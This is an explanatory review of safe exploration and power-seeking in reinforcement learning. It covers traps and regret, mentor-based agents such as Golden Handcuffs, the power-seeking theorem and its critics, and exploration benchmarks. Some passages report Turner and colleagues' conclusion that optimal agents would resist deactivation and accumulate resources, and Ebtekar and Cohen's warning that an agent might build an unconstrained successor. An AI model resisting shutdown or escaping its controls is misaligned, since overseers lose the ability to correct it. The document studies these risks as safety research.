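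The assumption matters because it limits how much reward the agent can lose from each mistake. Suppose the agent can always return to a good state within D steps and can earn at most one point per step. It then loses at most about D points per mistake, so if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the regret does too. If the environment contains a trap, one mistake at the start can lose the agent a point at every later step. The regret is then proportional to T, however well the agent behaves afterwards.

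Ergodicity also has a stricter meaning, under which every policy must keep returning to every state. *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that low regret does not require ergodicity in this sense, citing a 2010 paper by Jaksch and colleagues. The 2010 result still assumes the weaker condition that every state can be reached from every other.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a simple example to show why some such assumption is necessary. An agent chooses once between two actions without knowing which is which. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). If a coin toss decides which action leads where, any agent ends up in Hell half the time. The paper sorts solutions to this problem into three groups: assume that every error is recoverable,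 give the agent enough prior knowledge, or let it ask for help.

A place can be unsafe to visit even if a way back is guaranteed to exist. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a place with two possible ways home, of which exactly one works, and the agent can't identify which. Averaging over the possibilities can also hide the danger. Suppose a door is either always unlocked or always jammed, with equal probability. On average it opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that plans with the average will calculate that it can get through by pushing often enough. In fact it has a 50% chance of never getting out. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety accounts for both problems, but they prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that it can check.

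*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) calculates a minimum loss from planning with only average predictions over a finite episode. It compares two environments that such a planner cannot distinguish. In both, a crossing can lead to the goal in T blocks of actions, but in one it traps the agent with probability p. If an episode lasts L blocks, the planner's losses in the two environments add up to at least p(L − T)/2, rounded down. For an episode of 100 blocks, a crossing of 20 blocks and a 20% chance of a trap, the combined loss is at least 8 blocks. The result concerns planning with a learned model, so it applies even to an agent that has stopped exploring.

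### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one condition, an agent guaranteed to learn even without ergodicity ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

The analysis covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. These environments may change over time, but they never restart. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the *value* of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to the same range. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

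Both versions compare the agent's value with the best possible value from its current state. A robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. This is a much weaker standard than low regret, which would count the fall against the robot.

Under the *No Heaven* condition, no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to a value approaching 1, so the agent never reaches a point where it can expect almost perfect rewards from then on. It may still receive single perfect rewards, even infinitely often.

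The theorem applies to any event, such as the destruction of the agent. An event stays *accessible* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which the agent could follow a fixed routine of k steps and cause the event with at least some fixed probability c greater than zero. Under the No Heaven assumption, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because they reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

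The proof starts by showing that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some routine, such as driving off the stairs, only ten times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the eleventh time, after which every reward is perfect forever. A program can simulate it, so the agent must become optimal there too.
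3. The agent never makes the eleventh attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts in the same way.
4. In the second environment it keeps passing up a value of 1. By No Heaven its actual value stays below 1, so the gap does not shrink to zero. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal.

The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent must repeat every such routine infinitely often. If one of these routines destroys the agent with probability at least c each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − c)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. This is the same survival formula as before, but the agent now repeats the risk because it must test every possibility, not because it acts at random.

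ε-greedy exploration generally doesn't meet the standard of asymptotic optimality. With ε at 1/t, for example, it can miss features of the environment that show themselves too rarely. But if ε is fixed, an ε-greedy agent is doomed for a simpler reason. Whenever the dangerous situation recurs, it carries out any given k-step routine with probability at least (ε/A)^k, where A is the number of actions, so it too will repeat the routine forever.

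The theorem doesn't establish when an agent will get into trouble, which could be on the first day or after a billion years. With ten actions, ε = 0.1 and a ten-step routine, the chance of performing the routine through random exploration, (ε/A)^k, is 1 in 10^20, which an owner could safely ignore. The asymptotically optimal agents in the literature choose their experiments more purposefully, but the theorem doesn't give a timescale for them either. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. For example, a robot in a padded room with nothing that could hurt it satisfies the theorem from the start.

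Another objection is that the standard is too strict. A commenter on Cohen's LessWrong post *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal* pointed out that the agent has to do well even in universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People get good results without exploring for that possibility. Cohen agreed that one can be fairly sure about physics, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The proof does depend on the stranger universes, because the second environment in step 2 rewards the agent based only on the number of attempts. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that rules out such environments, though an ordinary experiment could still destroy it.

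Wei Dai asked in the same discussion why designers shouldn't use a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability and explores only when the expected benefit justifies it. Such an agent can stop exploring, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example of two buttons. The first always gives half a point. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and one point from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% probability to this never happening. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second button already gives a point. Trying it once and then acting on the result has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the value of any further attempt is at most about 0.455, so it never tries again.

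Cohen replied to Wei Dai that everything then depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Almost any policy is optimal for some set of beliefs, so a Bayesian agent may be cautious or reckless. Rohin Shah suggested a middle way in which the agent first learns a model it can trust, then explores only where the model leaves it unsure about the benefit but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. People do this when they try a new food, unsure whether they will like it but confident that it won't kill them. This works only as far as the confidence is justified, and the agent still needs a way to learn the model.

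### Asking a mentor

A mentor can provide that knowledge without the agent making the mistakes. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Since it starts with a finite amount to learn, the rate at which it hands over control falls to zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

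They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, and an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The experiment shows that a safe but aimless mentor can be useful, although this one knew where every trap was, and traps were the only hazard. Mentee also isn't guaranteed to be safe while it acts on its own conclusions.

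*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help an agent needs to avoid catastrophe. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the probability of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities, but it can rely on *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor recommends an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation is nearly as safe as taking the right action there. The loss of safety is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the situations.

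They first show that if the agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. In the worst case, catastrophe then becomes almost certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it completely.

The proof divides the range of situations, a line from 0 to 1, into many short sections, and a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, because local generalisation limits how much the risk can change over a short distance. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. A wrong action is fatal once in 40,000 times on average, but the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of survival is at most about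 1 in 77,000.

In this construction, asking about one section teaches the agent nothing about the next. The second result covers mentors whose behaviour follows more of a pattern. It assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that the class is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to master when mistakes are harmless. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero as the number of steps grows.

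The algorithm limits the number of mistakes with a standard procedure called Hedge, which gives more weight to candidate policies that have agreed with the mentor. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, the agent also asks the mentor for help whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take.

A robot can avoid catastrophe by never leaving its dock, so the 2025 paper also counts ordinary rewards. Plaut and colleagues allow irreversible actions, an infinite number of states and no resets. They define regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven falls further behind at every later step. Under similar assumptions, the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor questions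 again go to zero. The two results are connected because an irreversible mistake loses the agent at most about T points over T steps. If the total chance of such a mistake goes to zero, the expected loss grows more slowly than T.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bound on the rate of questions after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants. With n = 1, the bound falls to 1% after 100 million steps. With n = 10, it is still 53% after a million steps and reaches 1% only after 10^44. These are upper bounds, so a real agent might ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest starting the agent with recorded data. They also point out that their algorithm needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has yet built.

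### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to make an agent avoid unfamiliar actions by having it believe that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent is Bayesian and considers every environment a program could simulate, giving more weight to shorter programs. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it believes that trying a new scheme would risk a large loss for very little gain.

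Whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the prediction recovers. If the agent assigns probability b to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)b. When L is 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover. The mentor also takes control at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions.

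Ebtekar and Cohen prove a capability guarantee and a safety guarantee. The capability guarantee is that the agent nearly matches or outperforms its best mentor on all but a vanishing fraction of steps. The safety guarantee covers any event that a program can recognise. If the shortest such program is K bits long and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy will never cause the event unless a mentor has already caused it.

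The safety proof reverses the argument of Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in which an agent has to try everything because it cannot rule out that the next attempt leads to Heaven. The Golden Handcuffs agent cannot rule out that the first occurrence of a new event leads to Hell. If the event has a short description, the agent gives that possibility enough weight to hand over control.

The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe an event, so a catastrophe that takes 100 more bits to specify requires an L about 10^30 times as large. A larger L also makes the agent more timid, and because it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, it may never achieve things its mentors cannot. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, but they have not tested this. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without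 the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

The mentor's workload also falls slowly. In the schedule used for the proof, the mentor takes control at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and keeps it for ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. For a cleaning robot with γ at 0.95, the mentor would still be in control about a third of the time after a million steps (28 hours), and about 6% of the time after a billion steps (more than three years).

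### The mentor must be safe too

These guarantees all compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent that meets them may be no safer than the mentor. By the formula at the start of this section, a mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal accident at each step has a 63% chance of causing one within a million steps. An agent that copied this mentor perfectly would have the same risk and zero regret. Plaut and colleagues therefore say that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

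A mentor, however, only needs to know one safe action in each situation and doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues observe that a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous. Supervisors who veto an agent's actions have a harder job, because they must recognise a dangerous action when the agent proposes it. But a mentor who takes over midway has to deal with the results of what the agent has already done. A pilot who has never crashed may have no safe action left if the agent hands over the controls in the middle of a dive.

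## Theory: random actions compared with competent pursuit of random goals

The third claim is that an agent that competently pursues a randomly drawn goal can do more harm than one that draws its actions at random, though in some environments the agent that acts at random is more dangerous. Neither agent's behaviour depends on what people want.

### Ten choices and a hub

Suppose an agent faces a ten-step combination lock with two possible actions at each step. The correct sequence leads to a hub with nine exits, each to a different end state. Any wrong action in the lock leads to the same dead end. The agent stays permanently in whichever of these ten final states it reaches.

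A random actor tosses a coin at each choice, so it reaches the hub with probability 1/1,024. There it picks an exit at random, so its overall probability of reaching any particular end state behind the hub is 1/9,216. The random-goal agent knows the layout, and its goal is equally likely to be any of the ten end states. Nine of them lie behind the hub, so it goes to the hub 90% of the time.

| Outcome | Random actor | Random-goal agent |
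|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 99.9% | 10% |
| Hub | 0.1% | 90% |
| One particular end state behind the hub | 0.01% | 10% |

If one of the nine exits leads to a flooded flat and everything else is harmless, the random-goal agent is about 920 times as likely as the random actor to cause the flood. The ratio is the same if reaching the hub is the harm, for example because the hub gives access to a company's passwords. But if the dead end is the harm, such as a robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs, the random actor causes it 99.9% of the time and the random-goal agent causes it 10% of the time.

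The ranking therefore depends on whether the harm is single-step or multi-step and, if both kinds are present, on how bad each one is. With one harmful exit and a harmful dead end, the random-goal agent does more damage on average only if the harm behind the exit is more than nine times as bad as the harm in the dead end.

When a harm takes several steps, a longer task widens the gap between the random actor and the random-goal agent. With twenty choices instead of ten, the random actor causes the flood about once in 9.4 million attempts, while the random-goal agent still causes it 10% of the time.

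These figures are for a single attempt. If someone keeps returning the random actor to the start, its chance of having caused the flood at least once passes 10% after about 970 attempts. The random-goal agent keeps the same goal across attempts, so its chance stays at 10%.

Some agents fall between the two extremes. If the random-goal agent acts at random with probability ε at each choice, it reaches the hub 54% of the time when ε = 0.1 and 5% when ε = 0.5. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reports a similar decline in a score for how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests a goal. When calculated without assuming any particular goal, the score fell from 26.1 at ε = 0.1 to 2.9 at ε = 0.5 and 0.1 at ε = 0.7.

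### The power-seeking theorem

Going to the hub is optimal for most goals because most end states can still be reached from there. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions. They fix how actions change the state, then ask which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

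They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s and discount factor γ, the formula is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s and V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. The average runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

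Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the dead end can only get the reward there, which averages 0.5, so the dead end has a power of 0.5. An agent at the hub can pick the best of nine rewards, which averages 0.9, so the hub has a power of 0.9.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the ten end states have different rewards and the dead end has the highest. Swapping its reward with that of one of the nine other end states makes the hub the better destination. Applying the same swap to every assignment that favours the dead end gives a different assignment that favours the hub each time, so at least half of all assignments favour the hub. Here the swap can be made with any of the nine other end states, so nine assignments favour the hub for every one that favours the dead end.

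To define "most reward functions" in the theorem, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and list every version of it that can be made by shuffling the rewards among the states. One action is better than another for most reward functions if, whichever reward function they start from, the first action is better under at least as many versions as the second. The definition allows ties, although a further condition rules them out. It also counts every version equally, though they concede in a footnote that some versions may be more likely to occur in practice than others.

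One result covers the hub example. If an agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time, then for any given state where it could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, ignoring the game's own scoring. In one position, going left means immediate death and a "game over" screen that never changes, while the other directions keep thousands of long-term outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive. Being switched off is often like the "game over" screen in this respect, so they conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

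This result holds only if the agent is patient. In the hub example, the agent can reach the dead end in one step but needs eleven to reach any other end state. If all ten end states have random rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of γ reduces the share of reward functions for which heading to the hub is optimal to 0.9 × γ^10. That is 81% for γ = 0.99 and 54% for γ = 0.95. For γ = 0.5 it is 0.09%, slightly less than the random actor's chance of reaching the hub. Turner and colleagues also have results for every γ, but these apply only when one part of the environment contains an exact copy of another, including its delays.

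Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, so a few with a great deal to gain can raise it even if most have nothing to gain.

### Random policies and random rewards

The theorem compares actions in a given state. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, compare whole policies drawn in two ways. One way is to pick an action at random for each state. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then take a policy that is optimal for it. They define the *coherence* of a policy as

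probability of getting it from a random reward function / probability of getting it from random choices.

The hub example has 2^10 × 9 = 9,216 policies. Random choices produce each one with probability 1/9,216, but a random goal produces the policy "go to the hub, then take exit three" with probability 1/10. That policy's coherence is therefore about 922. A policy that makes five right choices and then a wrong one has a coherence of zero if the agent is at all impatient, because an impatient agent that prefers the dead end goes straight there.

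Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 small environments, with ten states and four actions each, to compare the two kinds of policy. Every action had a fixed result, and one action in each state left the agent where it was. They computed optimal policies for half of the environments, using random rewards on a random number of transitions, and drew random policies for the rest. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart without seeing the rewards.

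The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state forever, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from the states it visited. The optimal policies did the former less often and visited states that led directly to more other states. This fits the theorem's prediction that most goals favour keeping options open, although Xu, Ngo and Soto say they are only weakly confident in that interpretation.

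The difference nearly disappeared in less structured environments. When each action led to a random mixture of next states, 10,000 random reward functions produced a nearly even spread of optimal policies, and the most common one appeared only one to three times. With about a million possible policies, 10,000 random draws would look much the same. If the two methods produce the same spread of policies, they also do the same harm on average. The third claim therefore depends on the environment having some structure, such as a hub that is easy to reach on purpose but hard to reach by accident.

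A random policy in this experiment differs slightly from random exploration. It picks an action for each state once and repeats it on every return, so it soon gets caught in a loop, whereas an ε-greedy agent draws again on each visit. The difference doesn't matter in the hub example, because the agent never faces the same choice twice.

Measuring coherence in trained agents has proved harder. For *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera trained some agents in a simulated 500-state taxi game with rewards in every state and others with rewards in only about 1% of states. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the resulting policies. To test the classifier, they changed 70 to 80 actions in ordinary taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals, which Xu and Rivera report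 as a failure. An earlier post on the same project, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, had presented a similar test as a success.

### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

The 90% figure depends on treating the ten end states as equally likely goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the choice of end states can matter. Suppose the designers replace the state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep or counting goats, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

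If 1,000 harmless states replaced the dead end in the hub example, only 9 of the 1,009 equally likely goals would lie behind the hub, and the random-goal agent would go there 0.9% of the time instead of 90%. One could reply that these states should count as one, because no sensible agent would care about the difference between counting sheep and counting goats. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If an agent can value a thousand states as if they were one, the number of states no longer determines what it is likely to do.

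The objection undermines the 90% figure but weakens the comparison with the random actor less. Even with 1,000 harmless states added, the random-goal agent causes the flood about once in 1,009 attempts, still nine times as often as the random actor. The random actor becomes the more likely of the two to cause the flood only when there are more than 9,200 harmless states. Its chance of doing so depends only on the number of choices and exits, while the random-goal agent's chance depends on how someone lists the possible goals.

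Thorstad's second objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent, which maximises the rewards it actually has. The shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced them. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

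Thorstad also argues that capable systems are less likely to end up with wildly wrong goals. When asked to imagine curing cancer as quickly as possible, the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This shows that the model could recognise the plan as wrong when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task when nobody asks about the plan.

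The third claim still holds despite these objections, as a conditional statement about agents whose goals really are random. It does not imply that training produces such agents. It also requires much less harm than the argument Thorstad is attacking, which concludes that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The random-goal agent only has to do more harm than the random actor, and flooding a flat would be enough.

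### Choice, chance and the kind of goal

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what one can predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent with random desires. Gallow assigns a random degree of desirability to each way the world could turn out. These degrees are independent, have the same average, and are distributed symmetrically around it. In a one-off decision between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, however different their consequences.

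The 90% figure depends on the agent being able to choose its exit from the hub. If a lottery picked the exit instead, the agent would compare the dead end's reward with the average of the nine others. If all the rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, it would then prefer the hub 50% of the time instead of 90%.

Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires, or give them more choices later. The tendency to leave less to chance can be noticeable when there are three or more options. In one illustration, Sia picks the most predictable of three options 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%. Gallow finds no similar tendency towards survival, acquiring resources or self-improvement. A highly disruptive agent's survival, for instance, may leave more to chance than its death.

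Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because it takes too much time and the attempt may fail. The hub example leaves out this time and risk of failure. An agent whose goal is to finish a calculation may prefer to keep calculating rather than spend ten steps getting to the hub.

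Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power attracts agents with most goals. Tarsney's "random agent" has a randomly generated score for each final outcome and chooses the option with the highest expected score. The method of generating scores must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any combination of scores, and the agent must prefer some outcomes to others.

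Tarsney measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* available to it, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that a second does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also always lets the agent shift a little more probability towards whatever it prefers than the second does, the agent is practically certain to choose the first. But few real choices are like this, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

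Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the others at about 8.3% each. An agent that is satisfied with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome completely. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of success is 25% instead of about 11%. We can't predict which position most agents would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

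The same distinction can reverse the result of the hub example. Suppose the random-goal agent likes nine of the ten end states equally and dislikes one, chosen at random. If it is even slightly impatient, it takes the dead end, which is closest, unless that is the one it dislikes, so it goes to the hub only 10% of the time. The goals are still drawn without favoring any end state, but an agent that likes most end states equally has little reason to go past the nearest one.

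Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power is worth seeking for nearly every goal, unless the agent already expects a very good result or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. In a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can realistically gain such control, the general result may have very little predictive value. Tarsney also does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals.

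### From optimal agents to trained ones

The power-seeking theorem is also limited to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. They still expect the main conclusions to carry over.

A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of optimality. It covers many decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. If the procedure can be redirected to each of the nine exits as easily as to the dead end, most settings still lead to the hub, even if the agent plans imperfectly.

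This leaves open whether training produces a procedure of that kind. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained policies tend to seek power for most reward settings "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". A policy trained to clean floors may instead have learned habits that earned rewards in the training rooms. In a new building, those habits may not lead to any particular place, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect the policy to find the hub.

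### Explorers that behave like random-goal agents

Some exploration methods come close to deliberately pursuing random goals. In *posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. At the start of each episode, it draws one environment from this distribution, works out the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates the distribution with what it has seen.

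Suppose such an agent knows the layout of the hub example but not which of the ten end states holds the reward. On its first episode, it picks one of the ten at random and goes straight there, as a random-goal agent would. If it finds no reward, it picks again from the remaining end states. It takes 5.5 episodes on average to find the reward. If one of the other end states is the flood, the agent has a 50% chance of causing the flood before it finds the reward, compared with about 0.06% for a random actor making the same number of attempts.

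The agent can also behave like the random actor because it lacks knowledge. Suppose it knows that the reward is behind the hub but not which of the two actions is right at each choice. Its first draw is a guess at the whole sequence, so it reaches the hub on its first attempt with probability 1/1,024. But it learns from each visit to the dead end which choice was wrong, and it never repeats that mistake. It makes five mistakes on average and reaches the hub on about its sixth attempt.

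The power-seeking theorem describes an agent that already acts as though it knew the environment, whereas an exploring agent learns about it as it acts. In this example, the exploring agent's chance of multi-step harm starts as low as the random actor's and rises within a few episodes. If the dead end is a real trap and nobody resets the agent, it falls in on its first attempt 99.9% of the time, before that rise can happen, so planning a coherent route doesn't protect it.

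Exact posterior sampling is too slow for large tasks. Bootstrapped DQN, which Ian Osband and others introduced in 2016, approximates it with a neural network that has several output branches, each trained on a different random selection of the agent's experience. In each episode, the agent randomly picks one branch and follows its value estimates. Before training, those estimates are arbitrary and may not form a coherent plan. In the hub example, a branch might assign a higher value to the right action at the first choice and to the wrong one at the second. At this stage the agent behaves like one of Xu, Ngo and Soto's random policies. It begins to resemble a random-goal agent only once training has linked each choice to its later consequences.

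Other methods have the agent set its own goals, such as "be in this square", and practise reaching them. The agent learns a policy that takes the goal as an input. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021) compares several ways of choosing these goals. The most common is to draw uniformly from all states except the starting one. Another favours states the agent has rarely visited. In a test with two rooms, where the agent had only a very small chance of getting into the second, favouring rarely visited states led it to spend too many attempts on states that were too hard to reach.

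Under the second rule, an agent in the hub example that has often visited the dead end but never gone through the hub would concentrate on the exits. Even with a uniform draw, changing goals increases the danger. If the agent draws a new goal from the ten end states in each episode and can reach all of them, it has an 88% chance of causing the flood at least once in 20 episodes. A random-goal agent that keeps its first goal has a 10% chance, and a random actor has about a 0.2% chance. A designer could remove the flood from the list of goals, but only after recognising it as a hazard.

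The danger of pursuing random goals depends in practice on whether the agent reaches them. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) tests agents on an open eight-by-eight grid, with a new random start and goal in every training episode. Goals at the edge were harder to reach, so a second version chose each edge square as the goal three times as often as each interior square. This changed where the agents learned consistent routes, but some still ended up in the wrong places, and results continued to vary between training runs. Agents with random goals therefore did not always pursue them competently, even on a small grid.

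## Experiments in simulators: rewards found and harm done

Cliff walking, an exercise in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, shows that the danger of a random action depends on where the agent's policy has taken it. R Documentation's *Cliff_walking* describes a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The ten squares between them are the cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping onto the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while a detour through the top row takes 17.

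Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning with a similar algorithm called SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), using ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1 for both. After each move, both algorithms adjust their estimate for that move towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in the new square, even if the agent then does something else. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random. Q-learning therefore values the squares beside the cliff as if the agent will never step off it at random, and it learns the 13-move route. SARSA's estimates for those squares take the falls into account, so it learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

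With four actions, an ε-greedy agent accidentally steps towards the cliff on 2.5% of its moves along the edge, so it falls on about 22% of ten-square crossings. These falls reduce the Q-learning agent's score by about 29 points per episode on average, while a detour through the top row would reduce it by only 4. Q-learning has found the better plan but scores lower while it keeps exploring. If ε gradually decreases to zero, both algorithms end up on the short route.

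A single step can cause the harm here, and a competent plan increases the risk by keeping the agent one step from the edge. SARSA reduces the risk, but only after the agent has fallen enough times to learn from it. If the cliff were a trap, a Q-learning agent that had already learned the short route would have a 92% chance of falling in within ten crossings.

### Chains of growing length

An agent in the cliff grid loses a point with every move, so it soon has feedback to learn from. Many tasks lack such frequent feedback, partly because a reward for reaching the goal is much easier to write down than a reward for every useful step. Morere and Ramos (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that detailed rewards take expert knowledge to design, and that bad ones often lead to unexpected behaviour.

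Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tested exploration on chains of N states in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. The agent starts next to the left end, which gives 0.001 points, while the right end gives 1 point. Each episode lasts N + 9 steps, and the best possible total is 10. An algorithm passed if it reached that total in 100 episodes within a limit of 2,000. Methods that explore without planning ahead are expected to need at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes to pass, which exceeds the limit from N = 22 onwards.

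Only Bootstrapped DQN, which picks one value estimate at random and uses it for a whole episode, did well on long chains. One of the agents it beat used the same network and set of estimates but picked a new estimate at every step. This is good evidence that keeping one estimate for the whole episode made the difference.

*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) describes another way to make exploration persistent. Random noise was added to the parameters of the agent's network at the start of each episode and kept fixed until the end, so the agent responded in the same way whenever it returned to a state. On the same kind of chain, ε-greedy failed completely once N was moderately large, and parameter noise learned faster than Bootstrapped DQN. Plappert and colleagues warn that the chain is an extremely easy test for their method, because the correct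 move is always "right" and a network that happens to favour it in every state solves the chain immediately.

The deep sea task removes this shortcut by varying by square which action moves the agent right. The agent descends one row per step and must move right every time to reach the reward. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports results for 10,000 episodes at N = 10, where choosing actions at random would find the reward about ten times. Bootstrapped DQN failed in 169 episodes. DQN and A2C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly, failed in all 10,000.

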